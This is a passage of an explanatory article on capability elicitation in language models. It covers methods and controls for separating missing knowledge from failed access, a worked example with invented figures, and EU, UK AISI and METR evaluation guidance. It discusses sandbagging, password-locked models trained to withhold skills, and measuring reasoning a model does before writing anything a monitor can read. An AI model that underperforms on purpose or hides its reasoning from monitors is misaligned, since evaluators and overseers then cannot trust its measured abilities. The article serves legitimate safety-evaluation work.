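| Vary order and wording | The original prompt was a poor cue or put information too late | Picking the best of many prompts, or a wording that hints at the answer | Choose the prompt on other questions and check it for hints |
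| Repeat the question | A second reading helps | Extra length | Add a different question of the same length |
| Add filler | Extra positions after the question help | A change in response format or attention | Put the filler before the question and count every response |
| Allow thinking | Written results or cues make the facts usable | Inference from other facts, or extra guesses | Allow equal numbers of attempts and include unanswerable questions about invented people |
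| Test recognition or train a probe | The model can distinguish the right answer | Ruling out wrong options, or learning by the probe | Shuffle the options and train a text-only classifier |
| Patch hidden states | Needed information came too late or in the wrong form | Trying many layers, or a random disturbance | Fix the layers in advance and insert unrelated states |
| Fine-tune | The model can learn to use facts it already stores | New knowledge | Test on facts absent from the training data |

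The evaluator tests the component facts first because the other results are hard to interpret without them. If the model can't state one, such as the name of Lennon's spouse, the evaluator still has to test whether the model can state it when given a different cue.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one paraphrase, its average accuracy across paraphrases, and the share it answers correctly in every paraphrase. It treats the first figure as a sign of latent knowledge. But that figure also rises with the number of paraphrases. A model that guesses among four options would answer at least one of five paraphrases correctly 76 percent of the time, so an evaluator should also report the figure for questions whose answers the model can't know.

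Comparing repeated text with filler helps separate the effect of a second reading from the effect of extra positions. Thinking also adds words that the model generated. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helped even when the model had the same number of attempts without it.

Recognition tests and probes can detect facts that a model fails to produce. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on a Llama model's hidden states were 94.0 percent accurate at identifying three labels that describe what a query requires. The model itself, given four examples, gave all three labels correctly 68.0 percent of the time. Part of the gap could be because the probes learned the labeling scheme during training. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on the probes' training examples and then ask it for the labels.

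Patching requires access to the hidden states, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Of these steps, it gives the most direct evidence about timing, provided the evaluator uses separate questions to choose the layers, which avoids the selection problem in back-patching. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can also cause low scores.

### Whether fine-tuning unlocks a skill or teaches it

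Fine-tuning comes last because it changes the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested fine-tuning on models that had been trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skill without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject area. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, was somewhat less reliable.

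*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for drawing out models' hidden skills. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, while worked examples and supplying the start of the answer did moderately well. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states, was not effective. These models had learned to withhold a skill, so the results are a poor guide to whether fine-tuning can fix a computation that finishes too late.

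The amount of training needed offers a clue about what it did. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Let ℓ be the model's surprise at a correct answer, in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that answer). For n training examples:

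EDL = Σ ℓ(example i, before training on it) − n · (average ℓ of the final model on new examples)

Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, at 2 bits per answer, and ends at 0.2 bits. If it improves after ten examples, its excess description length is about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If it needs 800 examples, the excess is about 1,440 bits. The small excess suggests that the model mostly learned which existing skill to use, while the large one suggests that it learned something new.

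Donoway and colleagues also predict that, as the training set grows, the information gained per example should fall steadily if training unlocks a skill, but may rise first if training teaches one. The rise can happen because early examples become more useful once the model has seen enough of the others. Learning the answer format can blur this difference, so they recommend scoring only the answer. As a control, they shuffle the training labels, which should bring the measure close to zero.

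Teaching models a related skill beforehand reportedly cut the information needed for a new task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from fine-tuning.

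Improvement after a small amount of training is weaker evidence that a model already had the knowledge when the question is about a single fact. Picking one of four possible spouses takes only 2 bits, so a training example could teach the fact as easily as it could help the model access it. It is safer to train on some facts and test on unrelated ones. Examples of other people's marriages can teach a model how to answer without revealing who Lennon married. If accuracy on the test facts rises above what guessing can explain, the model must have stored them before the training.

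Reasoning skills are harder to separate this way because a general method learned on one problem can solve another. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the usual reinforcement learning methods do not extend a model's reasoning beyond the limits of the original model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved 23.5 percent of them in one sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had mainly made existing solutions more likely. The paper also found a modest real gain in reasoning after longer training.

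However, reinforcement learning can also take a model past that limit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a Qwen model solved none of one family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts per problem, but solved all of them after training in stages. With 100 test problems, it failed at least 12,800 times before training, which puts its average chance of success below about 0.02 percent. The model may still have had some ability at that level, but no realistic number of attempts would have revealed it.

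*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests comparing success rates over many attempts before and after training. If only the single-attempt score rises, training has mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Training has extended the range of problems the model can solve if it now succeeds on some that it never solved before in the same number of attempts.

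### An example with 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 100 two-hop questions, each with four options. The figures below are invented. The model answers each question immediately eight times, with the right option appearing twice in each position, and averages R = 55 correct answers. If it can answer K questions and guesses at random on the rest, then:

R = K + (100 − K) / 4, so K = (4R − 100) / 3

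This gives K = 40. The correction assumes that the model has no useful information about the other 60 questions. If it could rule out one wrong option on each, it would guess 20 of them correctly instead of 15, and the formula would give 47. If it consistently preferred a wrong option, the formula would underestimate K.

The evaluator next asks for the component facts separately, without answer options. The model gives both facts correctly for 82 questions and misses one fact in each of the other 18. When given four options for each missed fact, it averages 9 correct answers, or 6 after correcting for guessing. By these tests, it stores both facts for 82 to 88 questions.

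The remaining steps give these results.

| Conditions | Average correct | Corrected for guessing | Control, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55 | 40 | |
| Better order and wording, chosen on other questions | 58 | 44 | |
| Better prompt, question repeated | 64 | 52 | 44 with a different question added |
| Better prompt with filler | 61 | 48 | 44 with filler before the question |
| Better prompt with thinking | 85 | 80 | 0 on questions about invented people |
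| Better prompt, late state copied to an earlier layer | 67 | 56 | 48 with an unrelated state |
| Fine-tuned on other facts, question repeated | 73 | 64 | 52 after training on shuffled answers |

Filler gives half the gain that repeating the question does, so extra positions may explain part of that gain but probably not all of it. With thinking, the model correctly answers close to 82 questions, the number for which it could state both facts. This suggests that few errors remain once it can write out the intermediate answer. After fine-tuning, the evaluator asks for the component facts again. If the model still gives both for 82 questions, the training probably improved how it combines facts without adding many new ones.

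The copied state helps with 8 more questions than an unrelated state does. Those 8 are the best candidates for timing failures, though the copied state may also have helped by passing through the same layers twice. The other access failures could have a different cause, or the evaluator may have picked the wrong layers.

The model's latent capability depends on what the evaluator allows. Without visible reasoning, the model can answer at least 52 questions correctly before fine-tuning and at least 64 after. With thinking, it can answer at least 80.

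Assuming the model stores both facts for the 40 questions it could answer at first, it lacks a needed fact for 12 to 18 questions and has an access failure on 42 to 48. Luck in guessing could shift the original 40 by about 3 in either direction, so a fair estimate is 39 to 51 access failures.

### What current standards require

The European Commission describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The rules it covers took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them.

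*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter on the most advanced models, requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds of its expected use. The chapter defines "state of the art" only as the forefront of the field beyond best practice, which leaves the amount of effort largely to judgment.

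The chapter also requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes hidden states, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. With that access, an evaluator could carry out every step of the sequence, including probes and patching. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

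The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and guarding against test data leaking into training. The institute's researchers report failed methods as well as successful ones. They also vary the elicitation to represent malicious users with different skills and computing resources. The institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

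METR (2024) proposed guidelines that sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Evaluators correct "spurious" failures, such as refusals and software bugs, wherever they appear. They try to fix "real" failures on a separate development set, but count any that remain when scoring the test set. A third category covers failures that are easy to fix on one task, though the fix may cause problems on others. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and suggested trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

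METR's list of real failures includes both a lack of domain knowledge and difficulty using information from earlier in the prompt, so a missing fact and a failure of access can fall into the same category. Grouping them makes sense for estimating what a model can do after moderate effort, but an evaluator who wants to know why the model failed also needs to test whether it knows each fact the task requires.

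Developers report some of this work in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared these reports with the requirements of the EU Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is appropriate when a user could recognize the right answer, but it overstates how useful the model would be to someone who can't check the answers.

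### Ordinary use and determined users

Testing a model exactly as people will use it gives a better measure of whether to trust its answers at work. Someone who asks a question once, with the default settings, gains nothing from an answer that appears only after fine-tuning. The score also reflects refusals and other restrictions that affect what users receive.

A developer deciding whether a dangerous capability makes a model unsafe to release can't rely on a score from ordinary conditions, which would miss what more determined users could get the model to do. METR notes that people may fine-tune a stolen or openly released model, and that it is hard to limit what clever prompting will achieve once millions of people can try. Hofstätter and colleagues note that users have sometimes found hidden capabilities long after a model's release.

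But an evaluator can also overestimate what determined users could achieve. A method may require the right answers, expert graders or an enormous budget, which those users may not have. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of computing budgets, which would show what can be obtained with little compute and what requires substantial resources.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two methods suited to separating missing knowledge from failed access: prompting a version of the model without safety restrictions, and fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. The first lets developers reuse one model for many tests. The second can adjust the model directly to the task, but it needs controls to check whether the model learned something new during fine-tuning.

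Evaluations of reasoning without visible text should keep the token limit that other tests remove. These evaluations measure what a model can work out before it writes anything that a person or a monitoring program could read. If the model is allowed to think first, it does some of that work in readable text. In the example, the score would rise from 64 to 80 or more, but it would no longer measure what the model can do without writing.

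The evaluator should still look for the best prompt, worked examples, repeats, filler and fine-tuning, since none of these requires the model to write out its reasoning. The evaluator should supply the filler, because text the model chooses could carry intermediate results. The evaluator should also set a short length limit for the answer and count any response with reasoning before the answer as a failure. Dropping such responses could inflate the score by removing the harder questions.
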